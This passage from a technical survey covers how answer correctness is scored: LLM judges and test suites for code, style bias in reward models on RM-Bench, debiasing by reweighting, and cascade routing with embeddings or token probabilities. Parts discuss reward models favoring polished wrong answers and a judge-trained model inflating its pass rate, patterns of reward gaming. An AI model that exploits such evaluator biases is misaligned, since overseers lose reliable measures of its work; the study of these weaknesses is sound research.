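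The damaged models look almost as good as the original when judged by approval alone. Pass@128 hides the damage because a model needs only one approved answer out of 128 to pass. If a judge accepted 3% of wrong answers, and its mistakes were independent, it would approve at least one of 128 wrong answers with probability 1 − 0.97¹²⁸, or about 98%.

But the test scores are too low. MBPP's prompts omit the function name that its tests use, so a correct function with another name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the original model's Pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. Combined with the model's HumanEval results, this would raise its overall score from 44% to about 85%, which accounts for most of the gap between the judge and the tests.

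Fetanat did not repeat this run with the damaged models, but missing names cannot explain the whole gap for those models. For 105 of the 421 problems, none of the judge-trained model's 128 answers could be parsed. Its true Pass@128 therefore cannot exceed 316/421, or about 75%, so the judge's figure of 96.44% is at least 21 percentage points too high.

### What parsing and tests establish

A parser checks whether a program follows the grammar of its language, without running it. A Python program that fails this check cannot run, so the check can reject broken answers with little compute, as long as the system has correctly separated the code from any surrounding text. Passing the check does not show that the program is correct. The faulty solution to task 121 parses, and so does a program that uses a variable it never defines.

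Running tests provides much stronger evidence, but only about the inputs tested. The faulty loop would pass a test suite containing only [3, 3, 3, 3] and [2, 4, 6]. It returns the right answer for the first list because the values in the odd and even positions each add up to 6, and for the second because there are no odd values to add.

HumanEval has an average of 7.8 tests per task. If a fault affects 5% of possible inputs, there is about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that eight randomly chosen tests would all miss it. Good test writers choose inputs likely to expose mistakes, so their suites should catch more faults, but some wrong programs will still pass. Rathnasuriya and Yang note that even the expanded suites they used may leave some behaviour untested.

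The software that runs the tests can also mislabel programs. The missing function names in MBPP caused correct programs to fail. On HumanEval, an earlier version of Fetanat's scoring software could record a pass after loading a test function without calling it. The final version counts a program as correct only if it receives an explicit success signal after the tests finish.

These errors affect training as well as evaluation. If a developer used the two-list test suite above to label programs, an embedding classifier would learn from a faulty loop labelled as correct.

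## Experiments that vary style and correctness separately

In many of the comparisons so far, the correct and incorrect answers also differ in author, length or layout. Researchers can avoid this by taking one correct and one incorrect answer to the same prompt, writing each in several styles, and scoring every combination.

### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, applied this design to reward models. Their benchmark has 1,327 prompts covering chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers as detailed text with Markdown formatting. It then removed the formatting to make a plain version, and summarised the plain version to make a concise one. Three right versions and three wrong versions give nine pairs per prompt:

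- In three easy pairs, the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- In three normal pairs, both answers have the same style.
- In three hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

For chat prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o insert a factual error, and human annotators checked the result. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

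One chat prompt is about Schrödinger's cat. The wrong answer is the right one with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement". A reward model from the time scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Three imaginary scorers show how to interpret it:

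| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects every error | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always prefers the more elaborate style | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A scorer that judges only style has the same average as one that guesses, so the average alone can hide a strong bias. The table also shows that a model can score below 50% on hard pairs without favoring errors.

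Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The one with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs. On hard pairs, it scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Of the 20 models with the best averages, 13 scored below 50% on hard pairs. A chat model called SOLAR had the highest score in that group on hard pairs, 69.4%, but scored only 57.5% on easy pairs. It apparently had the opposite bias, toward plainer answers.

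The styles differ more in length in chat than in code. Concise chat answers average 40 tokens, and the detailed versions are roughly ten times as long. In code, the concise answers already average about 500 tokens, compared with about 660 for the Markdown versions. Normal pairs also differ somewhat in length. In chat, the plain detailed answers average 406 tokens when wrong and 351 when right, so a model that favours length would be slightly biased toward the wrong answer.

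### Reward models from 2025 and 2026

The best models from 2025 make far fewer of these mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a series of reward models on 26 million preference pairs. The table compares several of them with the 2024 leader and two baselines from 2026. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, built one baseline on Qwen3-8B, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, built the other on Gemma 2 9B.

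| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Same, with additional training pairs (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-8B baseline (2026) | 93.1% | 73.9% | 34.8% |
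| Gemma 2 9B baseline (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

The 2024 leader and the best 2025 models start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so size does not explain the improvement. Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute it to better data. Human annotators checked facts with search engines and used a language model to run code. Their verified labels then guided language models that labelled many more pairs. In a small comparison, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. Labels made with detailed guidelines and outside tools raised it to 74.2. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial model.

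The two 2026 baselines used much smaller datasets, of about 40,500 and 75,000 pairs, and their results resemble those of 2024. A recent reward model can therefore still have a severe style bias if its training data encourages one. The underlying model also matters. The Qwen and Llama versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 were trained on the same 26 million pairs but differ by 16 points on hard pairs.

High accuracy on RM-Bench also does not rule out other biases, because the benchmark varies only length and Markdown. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. According to Wang and colleagues, it documents lasting biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty, answer position, flattery and the style of particular language models. *BiasReducer* (2026) supplements RM-Bench's hard pairs with JudgeBiasBench, which covers seven cues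 such as assertiveness, appeals to authority and emotional tone. RM-Bench remains in use, for example in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026), which studies reward models that write out their evaluations.

### How these models relate to frozen embeddings

Most of these reward models are similar to embedding classifiers. In the usual design, as Miao and colleagues describe it, a language model processes the prompt and response together, and a linear layer turns the last token's hidden state into a score. A linear embedding classifier computes the same kind of weighted sum. But reward-model training usually also changes the language model, so the hidden state can adapt to the task. A classifier on frozen vectors lacks this advantage, so its RM-Bench scores could be quite different.

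Changing how the model pools its hidden states does not reliably reduce the style bias. In Miao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, replacing the last hidden state with an average raised hard accuracy from 34.8% to 43.6% but lowered easy accuracy from 93.1% to 86.0%. The overall average stayed at 67.3%. With the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, averaging lowered hard accuracy from 34.7% to 29.4%. Their own method, which adds layers to refine the hidden states and learns how to combine three kinds of pooling, raised Phi-3.5-mini's overall average from 58.0% to 59.8%, but hard accuracy fell to 21.1%.

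Sun and colleagues kept the language model frozen and trained reward models on stored Gemma 2B vectors. Their three-layer network takes 2,048 numbers as input and has 256 hidden units per layer and fewer than 600,000 parameters. They took 40,000 prompts for each task from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Language models wrote ten responses to each prompt, and an existing reward model labelled between 500 and 10,000 pairs.

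When labels were scarce or often wrong, the small networks matched or outperformed fine-tuned language models. Averaging the predictions of ten classifiers improved the results further, though it helped less when only about 5% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers needed so little compute that the researchers trained and evaluated 12,000 of them in less than a day on one server without a graphics processor.

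The tests measured only agreement with the existing reward model, so a small classifier would score higher by copying any preference that model had for long answers. RM-Bench suggests this is a realistic concern for reward models of that period.

Girrbach and colleagues also left the language model frozen, but they instructed it to judge the response. They read a rating from the judge's internal state in three ways. The first averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so a judge that gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4 produces a rating of 8.4. The second uses the probability that the judge would answer "yes" when asked whether the response is good. The third trains a linear probe on the hidden state at the point where the judge would write its rating.

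All three produce finer distinctions than written ratings, which often tie. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the same rating to both responses in about 42% of pairs. A system that selects the best answer would have to break such ties arbitrarily.

The probes' accuracy varied widely between benchmarks. With Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B as judges, probes chose the better response in 88–90% of pairs on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, compared with 59–61% for written ratings on a ten-point scale. On RewardBench, the probes reached 74–76% and the written ratings 82–83%.

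Some of the probes were trained on responses from stronger and weaker language models, with every response from a stronger model labelled as good. These probes had nearly the same average accuracy as those trained on preference data. Because their labels record which model wrote each response, they could have learned to recognise the style of stronger models. None of the study's benchmarks pairs every style with every level of quality, as RM-Bench does, and Girrbach and colleagues leave to future work whether a model could exploit the probes' ratings.

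### What selection does to a biased score

A small bias in individual scores can have a large effect on best-of-N selection. Suppose style and correctness are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 among the candidate answers, and the score uses the 5-to-1 weighting from the earlier two-feature example:

s = 1.0 × style + 0.2 × correctness

The score has a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each feature rises in proportion to its weight, so the selected answer has, on average,

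style = 1.77 × 1.0 / 1.02 ≈ 1.73

correctness = 1.77 × 0.2 / 1.02 ≈ 0.35

Choosing answers by correctness alone would raise the correctness feature by 1.77 instead. Generating more answers does not change the 5-to-1 ratio of style gain to correctness gain. With 500 answers, the average gains are about 2.98 for style and 0.60 for correctness.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer can reduce correctness if polished candidates are less likely to be correct. With a correlation of −0.2 between the style and correctness features, selection leaves correctness unchanged on average. With a correlation of −0.3, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates has a correctness feature about 0.18 below average.

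In *Smaller Models, Smarter Rewards* (2025), Groeneveld, Qin and colleagues measured how much selection improves real programs. They replaced the output layer of two Phi-4 models (3.8 and 14 billion parameters) with one that produces a single score. They then trained this layer and the last layers of each model to predict whether a program would pass its tests. The smaller Phi-4 model wrote the programs as solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of coding challenges, with 36 attempts per problem.

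The researchers also made balanced sets by repeating programs until each problem had equal numbers of correct and incorrect attempts, so that a model could not do well just by recognising difficult problems.

| Reward model | Training set | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, balanced test set | Pass rate, best of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion parameters | Original | 66.0% | 51.9% | 52% |
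| 3.8 billion parameters | Balanced | 64.0% | 55.3% | 50% |
| 14 billion parameters | Original | 71.7% | 60.5% | 54% |
| 14 billion parameters | Balanced | 73.8% | 65.8% | 55% |

Problem difficulty accounts for much of the accuracy on the original test set. The smaller model trained on the original data is barely better than chance when each problem has equal numbers of right and wrong attempts.

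Without a reward model, 45% of attempts pass. At least one of three attempts passes for 65% of problems, the most any selector could achieve. The larger model raises the pass rate to 55%, which is half of the possible gain. The reward models evidently detect something about correctness, but Groeneveld and colleagues did not measure whether the selected programs also had a particular style.

The best evidence for an effect on style comes from training. Liu, Yao and colleagues examined four reward models, each trained on 60,000 preference pairs from a different dataset, and four language models, each trained to earn high scores from one of the reward models. All four language models had the same training data and settings. They evaluated each language model on a chat benchmark with and without an adjustment for length and Markdown. The more accurate a reward model was on hard chat pairs, the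 less its language model's benchmark score depended on style.

The selection calculation predicts this pattern, but four models are too few to establish the size of the effect. The preference datasets may also differ in ways other than style. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, the correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and the trained models' performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07).

### When style is part of quality

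One objection to RM-Bench is that people often have good reasons to prefer an elaborate answer. In a hard chat pair, the correct answer might be a 40-token summary and the incorrect one a 400-token explanation with a single false statement. Someone who wants to learn could reasonably find the longer answer more useful. The objection is weaker for code that fails its tests or a calculation with the wrong result, because a clear explanation does not make either one usable.

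*BiasReducer* partly addresses the objection by using human judgments as the standard. Its Arena-StyleConflict benchmark contains 1,000 pairs from real conversations in which people's preferences conflict with the usual style cues. To do well on it, a model has to predict when something matters more to people than style, though that may not be correctness.

A response can also be longer because it answers the question properly. RM-Bench's safety section includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response answers the question, while the wrong one refuses and is usually shorter. A reward model that simply penalised length would favour the refusal.

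Separate scores for correctness and style would in principle let a developer value both. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested Nemotron-340B, which rates correctness and verbosity separately, and found that its correctness ratings clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety section. In mathematics and code, the ratings for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Adding correctness and verbosity ratings together can also cause mistakes. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) points out that a penalty for verbosity can push a long correct answer below a short incorrect one.

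### Reducing the bias and what it costs

Part of the bias comes from a modest imbalance in the training data. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that annotators chose the longer response 56–63% of the time in public preference datasets. Reward models turn this imbalance into a much stronger link between length and score.

One remedy is to add pairs of answers that differ only in style and label them as ties. If the style feature differs by d and has weight w, the Bradley–Terry loss for a tie is

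−½ log sigmoid(wd) − ½ log sigmoid(−wd)

This is smallest when w = 0, so every such pair pushes the style weight toward zero and does not change the correctness weight. Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 proof by Moya and colleagues that, in a simplified model of preference learning, training on such pairs reduces dependence on irrelevant features without impairing what the model learns about relevant ones. The method needs many pairs of answers that really are equally good.

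Wang and colleagues instead changed the weights of existing pairs. For each of 74,508 training pairs, they estimated how giving it more weight would affect a reward model's loss on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. They then calculated weights that should make the model better on hard pairs but worse on easy ones, and retrained it with those weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs.

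They tried a simple version, with one target for each difficulty level, and a detailed version, with separate targets for each subject. The table gives the changes in percentage points, along with the results they quote for SteerRM, a method that suppresses Markdown-related features while the reward model runs.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, simple targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
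| Reweighting, separate targets by subject | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
| SteerRM, on a different reward model | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |

The simple version made the reward model less dependent on style but no more accurate overall. It also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the best of several answers. The detailed version lowered it by 4.3 points. RM-Bench supplied both the reweighting targets and the test, so the gains on hard pairs may be larger than they would be on unfamiliar data.

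The largest side effect was on the harmless questions that sound dangerous, where accuracy on the easy pairs fell by 44 points with the simple targets. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which annotators had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. The method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Restoring their weights to 1 cut the drop to 13 points without reducing the gain on hard pairs.

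A cruder alternative that set the weights by length alone did much worse. It overcorrected until hard accuracy exceeded easy accuracy, and it lowered the RewardBench 2 score far more. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing length corrections also consistently raised hard accuracy and lowered easy accuracy. The paper's proposed adjustment, which requires no retraining, largely avoided the loss on easy pairs but slightly lowered hard accuracy for one of the reward models.

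Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, before any retraining. The same weights raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 points for a larger one, but by only 2.8 points for a Llama model.

For code, the simple reweighting changed the reward model's accuracy by less than one point on easy, normal and hard pairs. Before the change, the model scored 73.0% on easy pairs, 52.2% on normal pairs, where style is held equal, and 29.1% on hard pairs. Apart from style, it had learned little that separates working programs from faulty ones, so removing the style bias completely would have left its accuracy at about 52%, which is close to guessing.

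## Benchmark comparisons with other signals of correctness

An embedding classifier is worth adding to a system only if it beats the signals the system already has, such as the probabilities a language model assigned to the tokens in its answer. Researchers often compare these signals in cascades, where a cheap model answers every question and those with low-scoring answers go to a stronger, more expensive model.

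### How a cascade uses a score

Bouchard gives prices and accuracies for TriviaQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions. Llama 3.1-8B costs about $4.40 per million questions and answers 57.9% of them correctly. Llama 3.3-70B costs $40.20 and answers 83.0% correctly. A cascade always pays for the first model, and it pays for the second only on the share t of questions that it escalates, so its average cost is

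c₁ + t·c₂

Escalating 40% of the questions would cost 4.40 + 0.4 × 40.20 ≈ $20.50 per million, about half the price of the larger model. If the system chose those questions at random, its accuracy would be 57.9 + 0.4 × (83.0 − 57.9) ≈ 67.9%. With a useful score, the system can choose questions on which the larger model does better, raising accuracy above 67.9% at roughly the same cost.

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024) introduced a small learned scorer for this purpose. The scorer was DistilBERT, an encoder with 67 million parameters, trained on questions joined to answers, with labels for whether each answer was correct. Training changed the encoder's weights, so the embeddings were not frozen. One cascade judged from news headlines whether the price of gold was rising or falling. It accepted GPT-J's answer if the score was above 0.96, otherwise tried J1-L with a threshold of 0.37,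 and used GPT-4 as a last resort. Only 16.6% of the headlines reached GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate.

On the same headlines, a simpler cascade accepted GPT-J's answer whenever the average log-probability of its tokens was high enough. It matched GPT-4's accuracy while cutting the cost by 60%, compared with more than 90% for FrugalGPT. Some of this difference comes from the number of models rather than the scorer, because FrugalGPT could use three models and the simpler cascade only two. The task had only four possible answers, so DistilBERT may have learned to classify the headlines itself.

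### Embeddings and token probabilities

Bouchard's comparison is much larger. It uses eight language models, most of them from 2024, and five benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH (competition problems), and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks graded by execution tests). Bouchard split each benchmark randomly in half 50 times, using one half to train the scores and choose the models and thresholds, and the other half to test the resulting cascades. Because the best cascade depends on how much a developer can spend, Bouchard repeated the selection for 500 budgets and averaged the results.

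Five of the nine scores in the study are computed directly from token probabilities. For example, if a model gave the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, one score would be the lowest of these, 0.4, and another would be their geometric mean, 0.69. The other three of these five measure how far the model favoured the leading candidates at each position. A logistic regression combines all five to predict whether the answer is correct, and a second does the same with frozen embeddings of the prompt and response. The last two scores predict how much escalation would help.

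The table gives the AUROC of the two logistic regressions for the first model's answers, in the two-model cascades that Bouchard's search selected.

| Benchmark | Embedding classifier | Learned token-probability score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.669 | 0.798 |
| TriviaQA | 0.710 | 0.779 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.748 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.698 | 0.782 |
| MATH | 0.748 | 0.678 |

Token probabilities score 0.07 to 0.13 higher on four of the five benchmarks. The comparison is inexact because the search chose models separately for each score. The two MMLU figures may therefore be based on answers from different first models, and some models' mistakes are easier to detect than others'.

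Like hidden states, token probabilities contain information that the finished text lacks. A model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.51 and "Canberra" 0.48, but an encoder that processes the answer receives only "Sydney".

The amount of training data may matter too. Each score was trained on 527 to 999 labelled questions per benchmark. That is plenty for the token-probability regression, which fits six numbers, but not for a classifier with a weight for every dimension of an embedding. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) dealt with the same problem by using a much smaller neural network for embeddings than for token probabilities. With more labels, the embedding classifier might close some of the gap.

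MATH is the exception, and the wording of its problems may explain why. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) used nothing from two small models' attempts at MATH problems to predict whether they would solve them. The inputs were the benchmark's difficulty rating, the topic, five simple statistics such as problem length, and which model was answering. The AUROC was 0.83, though the test set had only 17 problems. An embedding of the prompt probably captures some of the same information.

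Token probabilities may also be less informative for mathematical text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found that models are more certain about digits, symbols and punctuation than about ordinary words. An answer's average certainty therefore depends partly on its mix of words and symbols.

The embedding classifier had an advantage on MATH, but of the nine scores, it produced the smallest accuracy gain when used in two-model cascades on that benchmark. Those cascades were 2.13 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget.

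### Why a high AUROC may not help a cascade

Escalating a question from a cheap model to a stronger one changes the result only if one model is right and the other is wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, both models answer 30 correctly, only the stronger model answers another 40 correctly, and neither answers the remaining 30 correctly. The cheap model's accuracy is 30% and the stronger model's is 70%. Escalating 40 questions at random gives an accuracy of 46% on average.

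Three imaginary scores rank these questions differently:

- A difficulty score is lowest for questions neither model can answer, higher for those only the stronger model can answer, and highest for those both can answer.
- A correctness score is low for all of the cheap model's wrong answers, in random order, and high for its correct ones.
- A benefit score is lowest for questions only the stronger model can answer, higher for those both can answer, and highest for those neither can answer.

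| Score | AUROC, cheap model's answers | AUROC, stronger model's answers | Accuracy after escalating 40 | Average gain over random escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40% | 0 points |
| Correctness | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% | 6 points |
| Benefit | 0.57 | 0.00 | 70% | 12 points |

The difficulty score identifies every mistake the cheap model makes, yet it does worse than random escalation here because its first 30 escalations are questions the stronger model also gets wrong. The benefit score produces the best possible cascade, even though it is barely better than chance at distinguishing the cheap model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

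The last column averages over every escalation rate from 0 to 100%. Bouchard proved a formula for this average:

gain = π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the accuracies of the current and later models, and A₁ and A₂ are the AUROCs of the same score on the current and later models' answers.

To derive it, rank the questions by score, from r = 0 for the lowest to r = 1 for the highest. A question escalates whenever the escalation rate is above its rank. Over all rates, that happens a fraction 1 − r of the time, compared with half the time under random escalation. Write U₁ = 1 if the current model's answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and define U₂ in the same way for the later model. Each escalation changes the number of correct answers by U₂ − U₁, so the gain is the average of

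(U₂ − U₁)(½ − r)

This equals the covariance of U₁ with rank minus the covariance of U₂ with rank. If a variable is always 0 or 1, its covariance with rank is π(1 − π)(A − ½), which gives the formula.

In the example, π(1 − π) is 0.21 for both models. The difficulty score's gain is 0.21 × 0.5 − 0.21 × 0.5 = 0, and the benefit score's gain is 0.21 × 0.07 + 0.21 × 0.5 ≈ 0.12. When the two models' weights are equal, as here, a score is useful only if it predicts the current model's correctness better than the later model's.

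### Question difficulty as a confound

The next table applies this formula to the two logistic regressions in Bouchard's study. The gains look small partly because they include escalation rates near 0% and 100%, where it makes little difference which questions are escalated.

| Benchmark | Embedding: AUROC for later answer | Embedding: gain over random | Token probabilities: AUROC for later answer | Token probabilities: gain over random |
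|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.599 | 1.38 points | 0.686 | 2.27 points |
| TriviaQA | 0.613 | 2.40 points | 0.654 | 3.20 points |
| SimpleQA | 0.584 | 0.03 points | 0.624 | 0.56 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.668 | 0.33 points | 0.692 | 1.72 points |
| MATH | 0.726 | 0.35 points | 0.660 | 0.36 points |

On LiveCodeBench, the embedding classifier predicts the second model's success (AUROC 0.668) almost as well as the first's (0.698), even though its input does not include the second model's answer. The most likely explanation is that it mostly measures how difficult the question is. The token-probability score's AUROC falls further, from 0.782 for the first model to 0.692 for the second, and its gain over random escalation is about five times the classifier's.

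The same explanation fits MATH. The embedding classifier's AUROC is 0.748 for the current model's answer and 0.726 for the later model's, so most of what it detects applies to both models. Its higher AUROC therefore gives it no advantage over token probabilities in choosing which questions to escalate.

Difficulty is a separate problem from style because it is a property of the question. Even if a developer matched correct and incorrect answers for length, layout and tone, the classifier could still reach a high AUROC by recognising hard questions.

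Bouchard tested the effect of difficulty with artificial scores built from the answer labels and random noise. Each score had an AUROC of 0.9 for its own model's answers, but Bouchard varied the share of the signal that came from difficulty, measured as the proportion of the other seven models that got the question wrong. In two-model cascades on LiveCodeBench, raising this share from zero to its maximum increased the AUROC for the second model's answer from 0.64 to 0.89 and reduced the gain over random escalation from 5.3 points to −0.1. The gain fell on all five benchmarks and became negative on three, although the AUROC for the first model's answer stayed at about 0.9.

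An ordinary AUROC can't reveal the problem, as the earlier example of easy and hard questions showed. Bulut writes it as a weighted average of two parts:

AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers are to the same question. A score that depends only on the question has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within questions. In Bouchard's benchmarks, each model answers each question once, so λ is zero and the AUROC consists entirely of comparisons between different questions.

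On 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut obtained an AUROC of 0.873 from a measure of problem difficulty that ignores the solution. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reached 0.806 just by giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark, which doesn't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones within a benchmark. Text encoders represent topic well, so an embedding classifier tested on a mixture of subjects could also score well by recognizing the subject and using its average difficulty.

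Token probabilities have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of token certainty on five reasoning models, using mathematics and science questions. In every combination, certainty was better at ranking questions by difficulty than at separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at separating the answers. Some of the token-probability score's lead in Bouchard's study could therefore also come from detecting difficulty, although its larger gains over random escalation suggest that it detects more than difficulty.

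### Training on the benefit of escalation

These results do not show that embeddings are poor inputs for a cascade, because the classifier was trained to predict correctness, and a cascade needs to know which questions to escalate. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule escalates a question when

P(later model is right) − P(current model is right) > c

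where c is the cost of escalating, expressed in the same units as accuracy. Judging the current model alone is enough if the later model is equally likely to be right on every question. It can fail badly if the later model is a specialist. A low score may then send the specialist questions outside its field, where it does worse than the first model.

Jitkrittum and colleagues proposed training on the difference in correctness directly. The label is U₂ − U₁, which is 1 if escalation turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if correctness doesn't change. Bouchard's last two scores are ridge regressions (linear regressions with a penalty on large weights) trained on this label, one with embeddings as input and the other with the five token-probability scores. The table gives the improvement of two-model cascades over the best single model for the same budget,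 in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Embedding, trained on correctness | Embedding, trained on benefit | Token probabilities, trained on correctness | Token probabilities, trained on benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.33 | 2.30 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| TriviaQA | 5.27 | 7.20 | 6.61 | 6.62 |
| SimpleQA | 6.18 | 7.60 | 7.45 | 7.79 |
| LiveCodeBench | 4.65 | 7.32 | 5.98 | 6.48 |
| MATH | 2.13 | 3.46 | 2.44 | 3.02 |

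With the new labels, embeddings gave the largest improvement of all nine scores on TriviaQA, MATH and LiveCodeBench, and the smallest on MMLU. On the four benchmarks other than MMLU, changing the labels added 1.3 to 2.7 points for embeddings but at most 0.6 points for token probabilities.

One possible reason is that embeddings represent the subject of a question well. If one model is better at geometry and another at algebra, knowing the subject helps to decide which should answer, even if it doesn't help to judge whether a particular proof is correct. The first model's token probabilities contain little direct information about the second model's strengths.

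A classifier that embeds the prompt and response separately cannot use the prompt to rank two answers to the same question. But the prompt can be useful in a cascade, which has one answer per question and must decide which questions to escalate. A poor predictor of correctness can therefore be a good router, as with the imaginary benefit score and its AUROC of 0.57.

Two other studies support training on the escalation decision itself. In *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026), escalating from Qwen3-4B to the larger Qwen3-8B turned a wrong answer into a correct one on 12.4% of questions and a correct answer into a wrong one on 5.3%. When only 10% of questions could be escalated, a router trained on the difference in correctness between the two models chose questions where escalation fixed a wrong answer 78% of the time. The rate was 65% for a router trained to predict the small model's errors and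 56% for one based on entropy, a measure of the small model's uncertainty. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's hidden states to predict whether a question needed escalation. The probe detected a signal that entropy and log-probability did not capture.

Predicting the first model's errors can still be enough if the later model is almost always right, because π₂(1 − π₂) is then close to zero and the second term of Bouchard's formula nearly disappears. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) argues that the corresponding term for the later model is usually much smaller. That does not fit Bouchard's results on MATH, where both logistic regressions predict the later answer's correctness nearly as well as the current one's and gain less than half a point over random escalation.

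The gains from benefit-trained embeddings may also be fragile. Bouchard had to train a separate regression for each pair of models, with at most 999 questions per benchmark. When the search could choose cascades of up to three models, test accuracy with these scores fell on all five benchmarks, including drops of 1.5 points on MATH and 2.2 on SimpleQA. Two-model cascades were still available, so the search must have selected longer ones that did well on the training half but worse on new questions. The token-probability version lost at most 0.2 points and gained 0.4 on TriviaQA.

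It is also unclear what the benefit-trained embeddings detect. Their AUROC for identifying answers that escalation would correct, averaged over pairs of models, was 0.72 on TriviaQA but only 0.56 on MATH and 0.52 on LiveCodeBench. These averages may understate how well the scores work in the best cascades, because they include pairs that those cascades do not use and leave out cases where escalation replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

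Bouchard did not test embeddings of the question alone, so it is unknown how much the response adds. If most of the signal comes from the question, there may be a limit to how accurate this approach can get. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routers that choose a model before any model has answered. They tended to learn which models are generally stronger, and had trouble predicting which would be right on a particular question. Their accuracy converged far below what a perfect router could achieve.

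## Studies of long reasoning traces

Question difficulty also complicates studies of reasoning traces. A classifier that recognises a hard question can often predict a wrong answer before the model has written any steps. A study can show that the trace itself carries information about correctness only if the classifier predicts better with the steps than from the question alone.

### Predictions before and during the reasoning

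Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three mathematics datasets: AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises) and Olympiad (competition problems). For each model and dataset, they collected 10,000 answers for training and 1,000 for testing. Half the answers were correct, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

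Their probe was a small neural network that took the hidden state at the last token as input. The baseline was an embedding classifier that used the same kind of network on a 768-dimensional BERT embedding. The researchers ran both on the question alone, then on the question plus 10%, 20% and so on of the trace. The table shows accuracy for the shortest and longest inputs.

| Model and dataset | BERT, question only | Probe, question only | BERT, full trace | Probe, full trace |
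|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5% | 60.0% | 50.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 66.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama, cn-k12 | 66.2% | 69.1% | 62.4% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 69.6% | 75.9% |
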